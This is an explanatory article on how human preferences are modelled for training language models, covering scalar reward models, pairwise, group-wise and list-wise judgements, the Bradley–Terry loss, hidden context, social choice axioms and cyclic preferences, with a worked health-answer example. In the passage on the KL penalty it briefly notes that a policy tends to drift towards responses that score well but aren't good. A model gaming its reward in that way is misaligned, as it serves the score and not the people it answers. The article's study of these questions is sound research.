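# Scalar, pairwise, group-wise and list-wise models of human preference

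## Preference models and the forms they take

A preference model is a statistical model of which option people would choose from several. In language model training, the options are candidate responses to the same prompt, which is the request a user has typed. Developers collect judgements about which responses are better, fit a preference model to those judgements, and adjust the language model so that it writes more of the responses the preference model rates highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers first tried it on simulated robots and Atari games, and it became famous with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

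A judgement that one response is better usually rests on several criteria at once. Someone choosing between two answers to a medical question may care about accuracy, warmth and length, but developers record only the choice. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) writes that modelling preferences at best "compresses a multi-dimensional reward landscape into a single scalar function", and most training does this by giving each response one number. Other methods compare responses in pairs, judge a whole set of them together, or learn from complete rankings. Whether a richer comparison keeps more of the original preference depends on several other decisions, which the usual names for these methods tend to hide.

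### How judgements become a training signal

Many later systems are variations on OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from GPT-3 and fine-tuned it to imitate human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts.

The researchers then collected preferences from annotators, about 40 contractors hired to judge responses. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the annotators ranked four to nine responses. The researchers broke each ranking into pairs (four responses make 6 pairs, nine make 36) and fitted a reward model to the pairs. The reward model was a language model with six billion parameters, altered to output a single number, or score, for a prompt and a response instead of more text. It was trained to score the preferred response in each pair above the other. This training used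 the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores.

The last step used no human labels at all. On another 31,000 prompts the language model wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring responses more probable. The field calls the language model in this role the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. In its usual form, training looks for the policy π that maximises

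$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy writes to it, and r(x, y) is the score the reward model gives that response. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from π_ref, the model as it stood before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Without a penalty like this, a policy tends to drift towards responses that score well but aren't good.

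Very little of the annotators' reasoning reaches the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first in training, but asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A ranking doesn't show which order of priority produced it. Annotators also answered separate questions, such as whether a response made up facts or gave harmful advice, but the reward model's loss doesn't include those answers. Annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a single score per response has to represent several people's differing preferences as well as several criteria.

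Since 2022, language models, called LLM judges in this role, have taken over much of the annotators' work, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats humans and AI systems as two sources of preferences for the same pipeline. Another change is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs themselves without a separate reward model but still defines a reward. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under π_ref, plus a term that is the same for every response to that prompt. Each response therefore still gets a single number. Preference training is also now only one stage among several. According to Lambert, a number of developers train up to ten or more specialist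 models and then distil them into a final one.

### Three answers to a health question

To see how the methods differ, suppose someone asks a chatbot a health question and gets three possible answers, A, B and C. Each answer has a score from 1 to 3 on three criteria, where 3 is best.

| Answer | Accuracy | Warmth | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
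| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Three annotators rank the answers, each by a single criterion. The annotator judging accuracy ranks them A, B, C. The one judging warmth ranks them B, C, A, and the one judging brevity ranks them C, A, B.

If the annotators vote on two answers at a time, A beats B by two votes to one, since only the warmth annotator prefers B. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. The totals show a three-way tie, while the pairwise votes form what is called a cycle. Each annotator has a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when someone pools the votes.

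### What goes in and what comes out

The four formulations differ most clearly in their inputs and outputs. The last column of the table below shows what the accuracy annotator would submit under each.

| Formulation | What goes in | What comes out | From the accuracy annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | A prompt and one response | A number | 3 for A |
| Pairwise | A prompt and two responses | The better one, or the probability of preferring one to the other | A over B |
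| Group-wise | A prompt and a set of responses | A choice, a sorting into classes, or a set of scores | A is the best of the three |
| List-wise | A prompt and a set of responses | A full ordering | A, then B, then C |

"Group" here means a group of responses, never a group of people.

A scalar reward model gives a response the same score regardless of any other responses. A judge can also score one response at a time, which is called pointwise judging. For example, a judge prompt in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) asks an LLM to briefly explain the quality of one answer and then score it from 1 to 10.

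*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) formulates the pairwise task as taking a query and two responses and producing a written critique and a label for the better response. Human annotators often get a finer scale than this two-way choice. Lambert describes a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which prevents ties. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only its direction.

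In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) recount that the field's first work on language models used group-wise judgements, in which people picked from a batch of four responses, and that later projects switched to pairs. A group-wise pick of A from the three health answers leaves B and C unordered, whereas a list-wise judgement ranks every response. The Ranking Reward Model in *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) is list-wise, since it takes a list of responses and outputs their order. The standard statistical model for rankings is Plackett–Luce, which treats a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining item. With two items, it is the same as Bradley–Terry.

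(Authors don't use these names consistently. The "groupwise" reward in *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) comes from ranking the responses, so in the terms above it is list-wise. Other papers call any judge that takes a whole set "listwise", even if it returns only scores. The inputs and outputs are a safer guide than the label.)

Judging several responses together takes fewer calls than judging them singly or in pairs. *RewardAnything* (2025) presents a judge that scores and ranks all candidates in a single call, whereas the computation needed grows in proportion to the number of responses for pointwise scoring and to its square for pairwise comparison. Eight responses therefore need one call, compared with eight pointwise calls or 28 pairwise comparisons. Joint judging also seems to be more consistent. In an experiment reported in *Prioritizing the Best*, a judge evaluated the same fixed responses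 repeatedly, and the average variance of the resulting rewards was 0.026 when it scored responses singly and 0.016 when it ranked them together. However, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) warn in *IRPM* that scores from a judge of whole sets can shift when the set changes. A judge may score A consistently each time it sees A, B and C, but give A a different score when C is removed.

### Four choices that come apart

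The term "pairwise" may refer to the question put to the judges or to the function fitted to their answers. It does not specify whether the criteria stay separate or what the policy finally optimises. Developers can make these four choices more or less independently.

Suppose the developers of the health chatbot follow the InstructGPT recipe. The three annotators each rank all the answers. The developers split the rankings into nine pairs, fit a function that gives each answer one score, and train the policy on that score. The judgements are list-wise, the training data are pairwise and the function is scalar, and none of them represents accuracy, warmth or brevity separately.

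"Pairwise preference data" nearly always means data for fitting a scalar model. Ji and colleagues write out the formulas for plain pairs, for pairs with a strength of preference attached, and for full rankings. In all three cases, the model gives each response one score, and only the loss differs. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual loss for each kind of label: classification for labels of right and wrong, the Bradley–Terry loss for pairs, and regression for ratings, where the model learns to predict the rating itself.

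Matching the model to the format of the judgments is only a custom. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists scored hypotheses that AI systems had generated. The researchers could have fitted the scores directly, but they used them only to establish which of two hypotheses was better, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the pairs, with one reward for each dimension of quality. Even the best of five candidate models agreed with the scientists on only about 61% of test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), people compared groups of agent behaviours in six test environments, but the reward model was still fitted to pairs. The interactive version of the method beat plain pairwise comparison in all six, and one reason the paper gives for such gains is that comparing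 groups lets people produce more judged pairs.

Pairs can also be used to train an LLM judge that takes one response and returns one score. Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) do this in *PaTaRM*, and so do Song and colleagues. Given a pair with a known winner, the judge of Song and colleagues writes several critiques of each response separately, ending each critique with a score. During training, the judge is rewarded for each of the winner's scores to the extent that it exceeds the loser's scores. The motivation is that pairs are cheaper to collect than ratings, but a judge that can only compare responses takes more computation to use.

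A judge can score criteria separately or combine them into one output, whether it sees one response or two. The prompt in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) gives an LLM judge two responses and asks for a single digit, 0 or 1, with no explanation, to cover instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and overall quality. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a judge that also compares two options at a time, but on one dimension at a time. The method collects about 30 comparisons per option for each dimension, asks about every pair twice with the order swapped, discards verdicts that change with the order, and fits Bradley–Terry to the rest to get a separate score on each dimension. In a variant from the same paper, the LLM rates each option from 0 to 5 on each dimension without comparing options. The pointwise prompt described earlier lists half a dozen factors but asks for a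 single score from 1 to 10.

If a pairwise judge compared health answers A and B on each criterion separately, it would return A for accuracy and brevity and B for warmth. If it gave a single overall verdict, it might return A, which would not show that B was the warmer answer.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress in *EvoRS* that a rubric (a written list of what a good response should satisfy) does not by itself determine the reward. A judge can use the same rubric to produce a graded score, a checklist of requirements passed, or a set of deductions for flaws. When they applied such mechanisms to the same responses, the distributions of rewards differed. For example, a response containing unsupported statistics may still get a high graded score after a criterion about grounding is added, whereas a penalty aimed at that flaw can lower the score. Their own system then combines these signals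 into the single number that the policy receives.

NVIDIA changed some of these choices between recent models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes training a chat specialist with an LLM as the reward model. The recipe for the earlier Nemotron 3 Ultra compared the policy's responses with one another. The new one compares each of them with a fixed response from a different model, Gemma 4 31B-it, and replaces the overall score with the mean of the per-rubric scores. The judge still compares two responses, but the criteria now stay separate until the averaging. If the rubrics were accuracy, warmth and brevity, and the scores were those in the health example, the policy would earn a reward of 2 for each of A, B and C.

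## How a scalar reward model is fitted and what one number leaves out

A scalar reward model is a language model whose last step outputs a single number. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. The network processes the prompt x and the response y together, and its top layer produces a vector, typically thousands of numbers long, at the end of the text. A linear layer then computes a weighted sum of those numbers, using learned weights, to give the score r(x, y). Training has to make this score higher for preferred responses, which requires a rule connecting scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

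### From choices to scores

Give every response i a positive worth w_i, and suppose the chance that someone prefers i to j is i's share of their combined worth:

$$\Pr(i \succ j)=\frac{w_i}{w_i+w_j}$$

A network can output any number, including negative ones, so it is easier to work with scores r, where w = e^r. Substituting this and dividing top and bottom by the worth of i gives

$$\Pr(i \succ j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}=\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

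where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the assumptions about annotators behind this rule. Each response has one true score. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's score and picks the response with the higher total. If the biases are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the difference between two of them follows the logistic curve, which gives the formula above exactly. Gaussian biases give the similar Thurstone model. Under these assumptions, all disagreement is noise around the true scores, so an annotator who cares most about warmth is indistinguishable from one who misread the answer.

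Now take N judged pairs. In pair n, the annotator preferred response y⁺ to response y⁻. The probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns a quantity to maximise into a loss to minimise:

$$L(r)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(r(x_n,y_n^{+})-r(x_n,y_n^{-})\big)$$

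The loss is 0.13 when the model scores the preferred response 2 points above the other, 0.69 when the scores are tied, and 2.13 when the preferred response is 2 points below. The size of the gradient on the score gap equals the probability the model gives to the wrong choice, so training concentrates on pairs that are ranked wrongly or scored closely. This gradient never quite reaches zero, so if annotators always prefer one response to another, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Only early stopping or a penalty on large scores keeps the gap finite.

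The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. This does no harm when training a policy, because the extra 5 raises every policy's expected score equally. The unit is also a convention. A lead of 1 means a 73% chance of being preferred only because the model fixes the spread of the annotators' biases in advance.

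DPO depends on the same cancellation. Its reward includes a term that is the same for every response to a prompt, so the term drops out when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Developers can therefore minimise the Bradley–Terry loss directly on the policy, but they still assume that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes. Sun and colleagues report other researchers' objection that DPO can overfit badly when the sampled preferences are deterministic, which is the same problem of an ever-growing gap between rewards.

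The formula also implies that odds multiply across pairs. If people prefer A to B by two to one and B to C by two to one, the model must predict that they prefer A to C by four to one. In the health example, the first two votes do go two to one, but people prefer C to A by two to one, which creates a cycle that no set of scores can fit.

Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, uses Bradley–Terry in its original role of rating players. Sun and colleagues count 130 chatbots there and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot. In a reward model's training data, a given response typically appears in only one comparison, which is too little to estimate a separate score for each response. The fit can still work because the network computes scores from features that responses share, so a judgement about one response also informs the scores of similar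 ones. Sun and colleagues prove that the fitted differences approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, provided the true score varies smoothly with the features and few comparisons are very lopsided. This proof gives the method a justification, but it assumes that a true score exists.

### What a score does not record

Suppose one person judges the three health answers by a weighted sum of accuracy, warmth and brevity. The table shows the results for two sets of weights.

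| Weights (accuracy, warmth, brevity) | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.7 | A, B, C |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 | B, C, A |

Shifting a fifth of the weight from accuracy to warmth moves answer A from first place to last, even though the answers are the same. A reward model fitted to the first person's choices would learn something like the first row, but its output wouldn't show that the order depends on those weights.

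The single score also leaves out how an answer rated on each quality. Under the first set of weights, A, which is very accurate and rather cold, scores 2.2. An answer with 2 for accuracy, 2 for warmth and 3 for brevity also scores 2.2. If a user later asks for more warmth, the second answer is the better starting point, but the scores don't show this.

Preference rates near 50%, which give a score gap near zero, are the most ambiguous because at least three situations can produce them. The two responses may be about equally good in every respect. One may be more accurate and the other warmer, with each annotator finding that the advantages balance. Or half the annotators may care only about accuracy and half only about warmth, so everyone has a firm preference but the group is split. Which response the chatbot gives doesn't matter in the first case but matters to everybody in the last, where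 asking the user what they want might be better than giving either response.

More comparisons of the same kind would not show which response is worth more on average. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this with two hypothetical populations choosing between response A, which is worth 0 to everyone, and response B. In the first population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. Both populations split 50–50 between A and B, so any method that uses only their choices must return the same answer for both and get the average wrong for at least one.

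### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the criterion the annotator had in mind, or a passing lapse of attention. Because the model gives one score per response, it has to average over hidden context, and they identify which average it takes in their main theorem.

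The theorem assumes unlimited data, with every pair of responses compared equally often, and a model free to give each response any score. At the best fit, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is zero. Writing p_ij for the share of people who prefer i to j, this means that for every response i

$$\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(r_i-r_j)=\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for i against all the others, and the right side is the number i actually gets. The fit has to match these totals, but not the win rate within each pair. Since a higher score always means more predicted wins, the scores must rank the responses by average win rate. Voting theorists call this ordering the Borda count, after a method that gives each candidate points for every rival ranked below it.

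The Borda count can differ a good deal from average benefit. The table below uses an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues' appendix, with three other answers, D, E and F. Each win rate includes the answer's comparison with itself, counted as half a win. The last column gives the scores that solve the equation above, with F's score set to zero.

| Answer | Value to 60% of people | To the next 30% | To the last 10% | Average value | Average win rate | Fitted score |
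|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| F | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |

D has more than twice the average value of E, and 60% of people prefer D to E, but the fitted model still ranks E first. This is because 90% of people prefer E to F, while only 60% prefer D to F, which gives E more wins in total. The model therefore predicts that only 46% of people prefer D to E. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known defect of Borda-like rules, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other option head-to-head.

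Each of the three original health answers wins two thirds of its votes against one rival and one third against the other, so all three have the same average and get the same score. The model therefore predicts an even split on every pair, which hides the actual two-to-one splits.

The Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that using it amounts to replacing each person's values with percentile ranks before averaging. D would get the same score if the 60% valued it at 4 instead of 10. They give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most users would prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but does much greater harm to the students who needed the information. Ignoring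 intensity isn't always a fault, because, as they point out, a system that caters to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The fitted order does agree with average value, under mild conditions, if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response. Ordinary carelessness might add noise of this kind, but disagreement over criteria probably doesn't, because annotators will be much more divided over a blunt but accurate answer than over a bland one.

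The same paper reports an experiment on real data in which the criterion was hidden. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The researchers trained one reward model on each part and one on both, then tested all three models on pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. The helpfulness model scored the harmful reply above the safe one 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7% and the combined model 25.1%. In judging helpfulness, the harmlessness model was 49.5% accurate, about the same as guessing, and the combined model was 68.2% accurate. Pooling the two criteria thus produced a model that judged helpfulness fairly well but preferred the harmful reply far more often than the harmlessness model did.

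They tried predicting a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. Responses on which the two criteria clash should get a wide distribution, and a cautious developer can rank responses by the low end of it. With one version of this method, ranking by the low end reduced the jailbreak figure to 13.4%, with helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%. Ranking by the average of the same distributions gave a jailbreak figure of 32.1%, which is worse than the ordinary model's. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a probabilistic reward model.

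### When everyone agrees and the model doesn't

Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, judge voting rules by axioms, or minimum requirements. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) apply two of these axioms to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking matches the majority preference on every pair, the scores reproduce that ranking.

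The table of D, E and F shows that the second axiom can fail. Majorities prefer D to E, D to F and E to F, but the fit puts E first. The first axiom holds as long as the model can give each response any score. If everyone prefers i to j, then anyone who prefers j to some third response also prefers i to it, so i's average win rate must be higher than j's.

Real reward models are more constrained because they compute scores from features. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and prove that Bradley–Terry and every other loss in a broad family then violate both axioms.

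In the counterexample, each response has two features. A majority of annotators want more of both, and the rest want less of the first and don't care about the second. Three responses have feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The majority rank them in that order and the minority in reverse, so every pair splits in the same proportion and the best fit spaces the three scores evenly. The only weighted sum that does this puts all its weight on the first feature. Adding a near-copy of each response barely changes the fit. Suppose the copy of the third response has slightly less of the first feature than the original, and its gain on the second feature is slightly larger than that loss. The majority prefer the copy to the original because its total is higher, and the minority prefer it because it has less of the first feature. The model still scores the copy lower, because almost all its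 weight is on the first feature.

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat the criteria as the voters. A Pareto failure then means that a response can earn a higher reward than another despite being less helpful and more toxic. They show that this failure can persist even when the reward model is more flexible, either a polynomial of any fixed degree or a network with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded weights. They conjecture that the same holds for transformers of fixed size.

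Changing the data did help. The loss is most sensitive to comparisons that are common or that involve responses far apart in feature space, so fitting these better can mean getting a rare, small difference wrong. For linear rewards, Hollender and Kraiczy recover Pareto optimality in an idealised setting where the feature differences between compared responses cover all directions evenly and have equal length. Covering all directions evenly is not enough if the lengths differ. Majority consistency still fails in the ideal setting, but they doubt that it is desirable there, because it would make the reward jump from one group's view to the other's when a group's share rose from 49% to 51%.

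Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. They prove that a failure can happen but don't estimate how often it does. In all of these constructions, the two responses that everyone agrees about are nearly identical, so a reward model that gets such a pair wrong may do little damage. Still, the results show that a single score can contradict comparisons on which all the criteria agree.

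(Ge and colleagues also construct a rule that satisfies both axioms. It works down the ranking, giving each place to the response with the most head-to-head victories among those that a linear reward could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. It is not a loss that one could drop into existing training code.)

### The case for a single score

A single score per response can still represent a preference based on several criteria. For a finite set of responses, this requires only that the person can compare any two of them, allowing for ties, and that the preferences are transitive. Each response's score can then be the number of others it beats.

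The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, from the 1940s, is a stronger result that covers choices under uncertainty, treated as preferences between lotteries. Lambert and colleagues describe it as the theoretical justification for reward functions. Besides the two conditions above, it requires continuity (roughly, any outcome, however good or bad, can be offset by suitable odds) and independence (mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't reverse the preference between them). Someone who meets all four conditions acts as if maximising the average of a single utility. A policy is a lottery over responses, so such a person would want to maximise its average score.

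These conditions do not limit how many criteria a person uses. Someone who always weights accuracy, warmth and brevity at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 satisfies all of them, and a single score preserves that person's preferences but not the reasons for them. Problems arise when the weights change with the situation, when preferences form cycles, or when the data come from several people, because the theorem is about one agent. Lambert and colleagues argue that human feedback strains the assumptions because preferences drift over time, sometimes within a single labelling session, and depend on how an interface displays the options, and because training pools them across annotators. The Bradley–Terry model also goes beyond the theorem by fixing the exact probability that corresponds to each gap in score.

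That extra demand may not matter much in practice. Sun and colleagues point out that many uses of a reward model need only the order of the responses. In best-of-N sampling, for example, the language model writes N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Any transformation of the scores that preserves their order leaves the choice unchanged, so a model can have badly wrong probabilities and still pick the right response. (The argument doesn't extend to the usual training objective, where doubling all the scores has the same effect on the policy as halving the penalty β.)

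If only the order of responses matters, Bradley–Terry is one of several options. Sun and colleagues compared it with ordinary classifiers that look at one response at a time and predict whether it won its comparison. Across more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets, the classifiers were generally better at picking the best of 500 responses. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. However, the annotator was another reward model with noise added to its choices, so a true scalar score existed by construction. The experiments compare ways of recovering such a score and can't show whether human preferences have one.

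A scalar model also scores each response separately, so picking the best of 500 takes 500 evaluations, while comparing every pair would take 124,750.

The best evidence for plain scalar models comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, in which Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept the Bradley–Terry loss and worked on the data. Human annotators checked a fairly small set of pairs under a strict protocol, using search engines and other tools. Language models then labelled further pairs, with the human-checked ones as examples. The researchers repeatedly looked for pairs similar to those the current reward model got wrong. A final automatic stage filtered tens of millions of pairs from public sources. The training set contained 26 million of the 40 million pairs collected.

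The resulting 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2 on seven reward model benchmarks, while the best earlier open model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. An eight-billion-parameter version averaged 79.3. Liu and colleagues also found that earlier attempts to improve one 27-billion-parameter reward model by changing its loss all produced variants with a lower average than the original, though they caution that this covers a single model family.

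So at least up to 2025, bad data limited open reward models more than the use of a single score did. But these benchmarks largely test whether a model can pick the response marked as better, so a model could do very well on them even if you couldn't tell from its scores why one response was better, or for whom.

### What remains inside the network

The score is one number, but the network computes it from a vector of thousands of numbers, which might still hold information about the separate criteria. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called MRMBench to test this. They freeze a reward model, take its final vector for each response, and train a linear classifier to predict a label for one criterion at a time. The six criteria are harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. An easy version has two labels for each criterion, such as harmful or harmless, and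 a hard version has three. If the classifier succeeds on new responses, the vector holds information about that criterion.

A single score still preserves a good deal of information about preferences. On the easy version of the benchmark, the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA-3-RM averaged 76.4% accuracy, compared with 71.8% for the benchmark's baseline, which was built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It beat the baseline on all six criteria, by 8 points on correctness but only 1.2 on verbosity. On the hard version, its average fell to 64.0%, compared with 59.1% for the baseline.

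No model ranked high on every attribute. On the hard version, RM-Mistral-7B reached 79.3% for harmlessness and 71.7% for helpfulness, but only 21.4% for coherence, where guessing evenly among three labels would give 33%. Some of these figures may reflect the classifier more than the reward model. On the easy version, five models scored exactly 90.9% for complexity, possibly because the classifier predicted the more common label every time.

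Wang and colleagues also trained ten reward models and used each to train a policy. For every criterion, the reward models' accuracy on the hard version correlated with their policies' win rates at above 0.8. The reward models were trained on different amounts of preference data, from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs, so the extra data might explain both the higher accuracy and the higher win rates.

A second experiment used the vectors during policy training. The researchers clustered the vectors of labelled responses for each criterion and skipped any new response whose vector was far from every cluster, on the theory that its score was less trustworthy. The resulting policy won 62.5% of comparisons, against about 57% with ordinary training and 54.3% when they skipped the same number of responses at random. The policy still received only the final score for each remaining response. The vector also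 held information about separate criteria, which a model with one score per criterion could have extracted.

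## Cyclic preferences and how common they are

No set of scores can reproduce the cycle in the health example, where the annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. How much this matters for scalar reward models depends on how often real preferences form cycles and whether those cycles contain information worth keeping.

### Where cycles come from

Ramon Llull noticed in the thirteenth century that pooling the votes of consistent people can produce a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet analysed the problem in 1785, and social choice theorists now call the pattern a Condorcet cycle.

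One person can produce the same cycle alone by picking whichever answer wins on more criteria, as if each criterion were a voter. Suppose A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and warmth, and C beats A on warmth and brevity. Counting wins ignores margins, unlike adding up scores, so A's two narrow wins over B outweigh a loss on warmth twice as large as either win.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies this rule to language models themselves, using their results on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. The voters are six measures such as accuracy, running time and output length. In 51 of the 57 subjects, at least one set of three measures produces a cycle among three models. The search covered every set of three measures, so this shows that such cycles are easy to find by searching, but not that a typical comparison is cyclic.

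Changing criteria from one pair to the next can also produce cycles, and *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) uses this to build artificial cyclic data. In *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, Amidei (2020) describes an annotator who compares two pairs of sentences on grammar and the third pair on fluency. He argues that the annotator isn't really being inconsistent, and that vague instructions such as "overall quality" make this switch more likely.

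The classic experiments on cyclic preferences in individuals are in Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky imagines an employer who cares most about intelligence but doesn't quite trust the test. If two applicants' IQs differ by more than 3 points, the employer picks the one with the higher IQ, and otherwise the more experienced one. Applicants X, Y and Z have IQs of 120, 123 and 126, and six, four and two years of experience. The employer picks X over Y and Y over Z on experience, but Z over X because their IQs differ by 6 points. These choices form a cycle, even though the rule seems sensible for each pair.

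Tversky tested whether people behave like this by offering Harvard students choices between five gambles, ranging from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4.00. The cards showed the payoffs as numbers but the chances only as shaded sectors of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. He expected some students to go by payoff when choosing between neighbours, and by the chance of winning when the gambles were far apart. He screened 18 students, kept the eight whose choices leaned that way, and had them make each choice 20 times over five weeks. The majority choices of six of the eight violated transitivity, five of them significantly in the statistical sense. One student chose each gamble over the next 75% to 85% of the time, but chose the first over the last only 15% of the time. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants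 afterwards, they were almost certain their preferences satisfied it.

He noted that the experiments tested whether he could produce reliable cycles, not whether people's preferences are transitive in general. He chose both the gambles and the students for that purpose. The pattern also depended heavily on how far apart the gambles' chances of winning were. In a single session with 36 other students, 13 showed it with the original gambles, but only 6 did when the chances were further apart.

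### What a score loses on a cycle

With the three health answers tied, the best Bradley–Terry fit has an average loss of log 2, or 0.693 per comparison. A model that could give each pair its own probability would predict two thirds for the majority's choice, with an average loss of

$$-\tfrac{2}{3}\log\tfrac{2}{3}-\tfrac{1}{3}\log\tfrac{1}{3}\approx 0.637$$

A model trained on no data would also have a loss of 0.693, so the scores capture none of the information in the votes about these three answers, even though the gap looks small.

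No strict order of the answers matches the majority on all three pairs. The order A, B, C matches it on the first two pairs but not the third, since most annotators prefer C to A. The reverse order C, B, A matches it on only one. The order A, B, C agrees with five of the nine individual votes, while a pairwise model could agree with six.

### An impossibility theorem and its reach

No score can represent cyclic majority preferences, even without the Bradley–Terry formula. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that whenever a majority prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher score. They prove that if no pair is exactly tied, such a score exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

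The first half of the proof is that no score can reproduce a cycle, because each response would need a higher score than the next, and the first would then need a higher score than itself. The second half is that majority preferences with no ties and no cycles form a complete ranking, which a score can reproduce just as it can one person's transitive preferences.

Checking responses three at a time is enough to tell whether preferences contain a cycle. Suppose a longer cycle has A beating B and B beating C. If C beats A, those three already form a cycle. If A beats C, dropping B leaves a shorter cycle, and repeating the step eventually leaves a cycle of three.

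(The theorem guarantees that a score exists when there are no cycles, but not that training will find it. The earlier answers D, E and F have no cycle, and Bradley–Terry still ranks them in the wrong order.)

To estimate how common cycles might be, Liu and colleagues start with three responses. These can be ranked in six ways, so they describe a population by the share of people who hold each ranking. In a simulation that drew these shares at random, about 6% of the populations had a cycle. The simulation treats every mix of rankings as equally likely, so this figure isn't an estimate for real annotators.

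Their result for many responses is more dramatic. With n responses and at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle somewhere is at least

$$1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$$

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The reason is easiest to see when each annotator picks a ranking completely at random. Three annotators can rank three responses in 6³ = 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, so any given trio has a 1-in-18 chance of being cyclic. Ten responses contain 120 trios, which means six or seven cyclic ones on average. Trios with no response in common are independent, so the chance of avoiding a cycle altogether shrinks at least as fast as 17/18 multiplied by itself once for every three responses.

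Random rankings are unrealistic, so Liu and colleagues also prove the bound for what they call the Luce model. Annotators in this model rank items by repeated choices, as in Plackett–Luce. The probability of choosing an item is proportional to its worth, and worths stay within fixed limits. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences.
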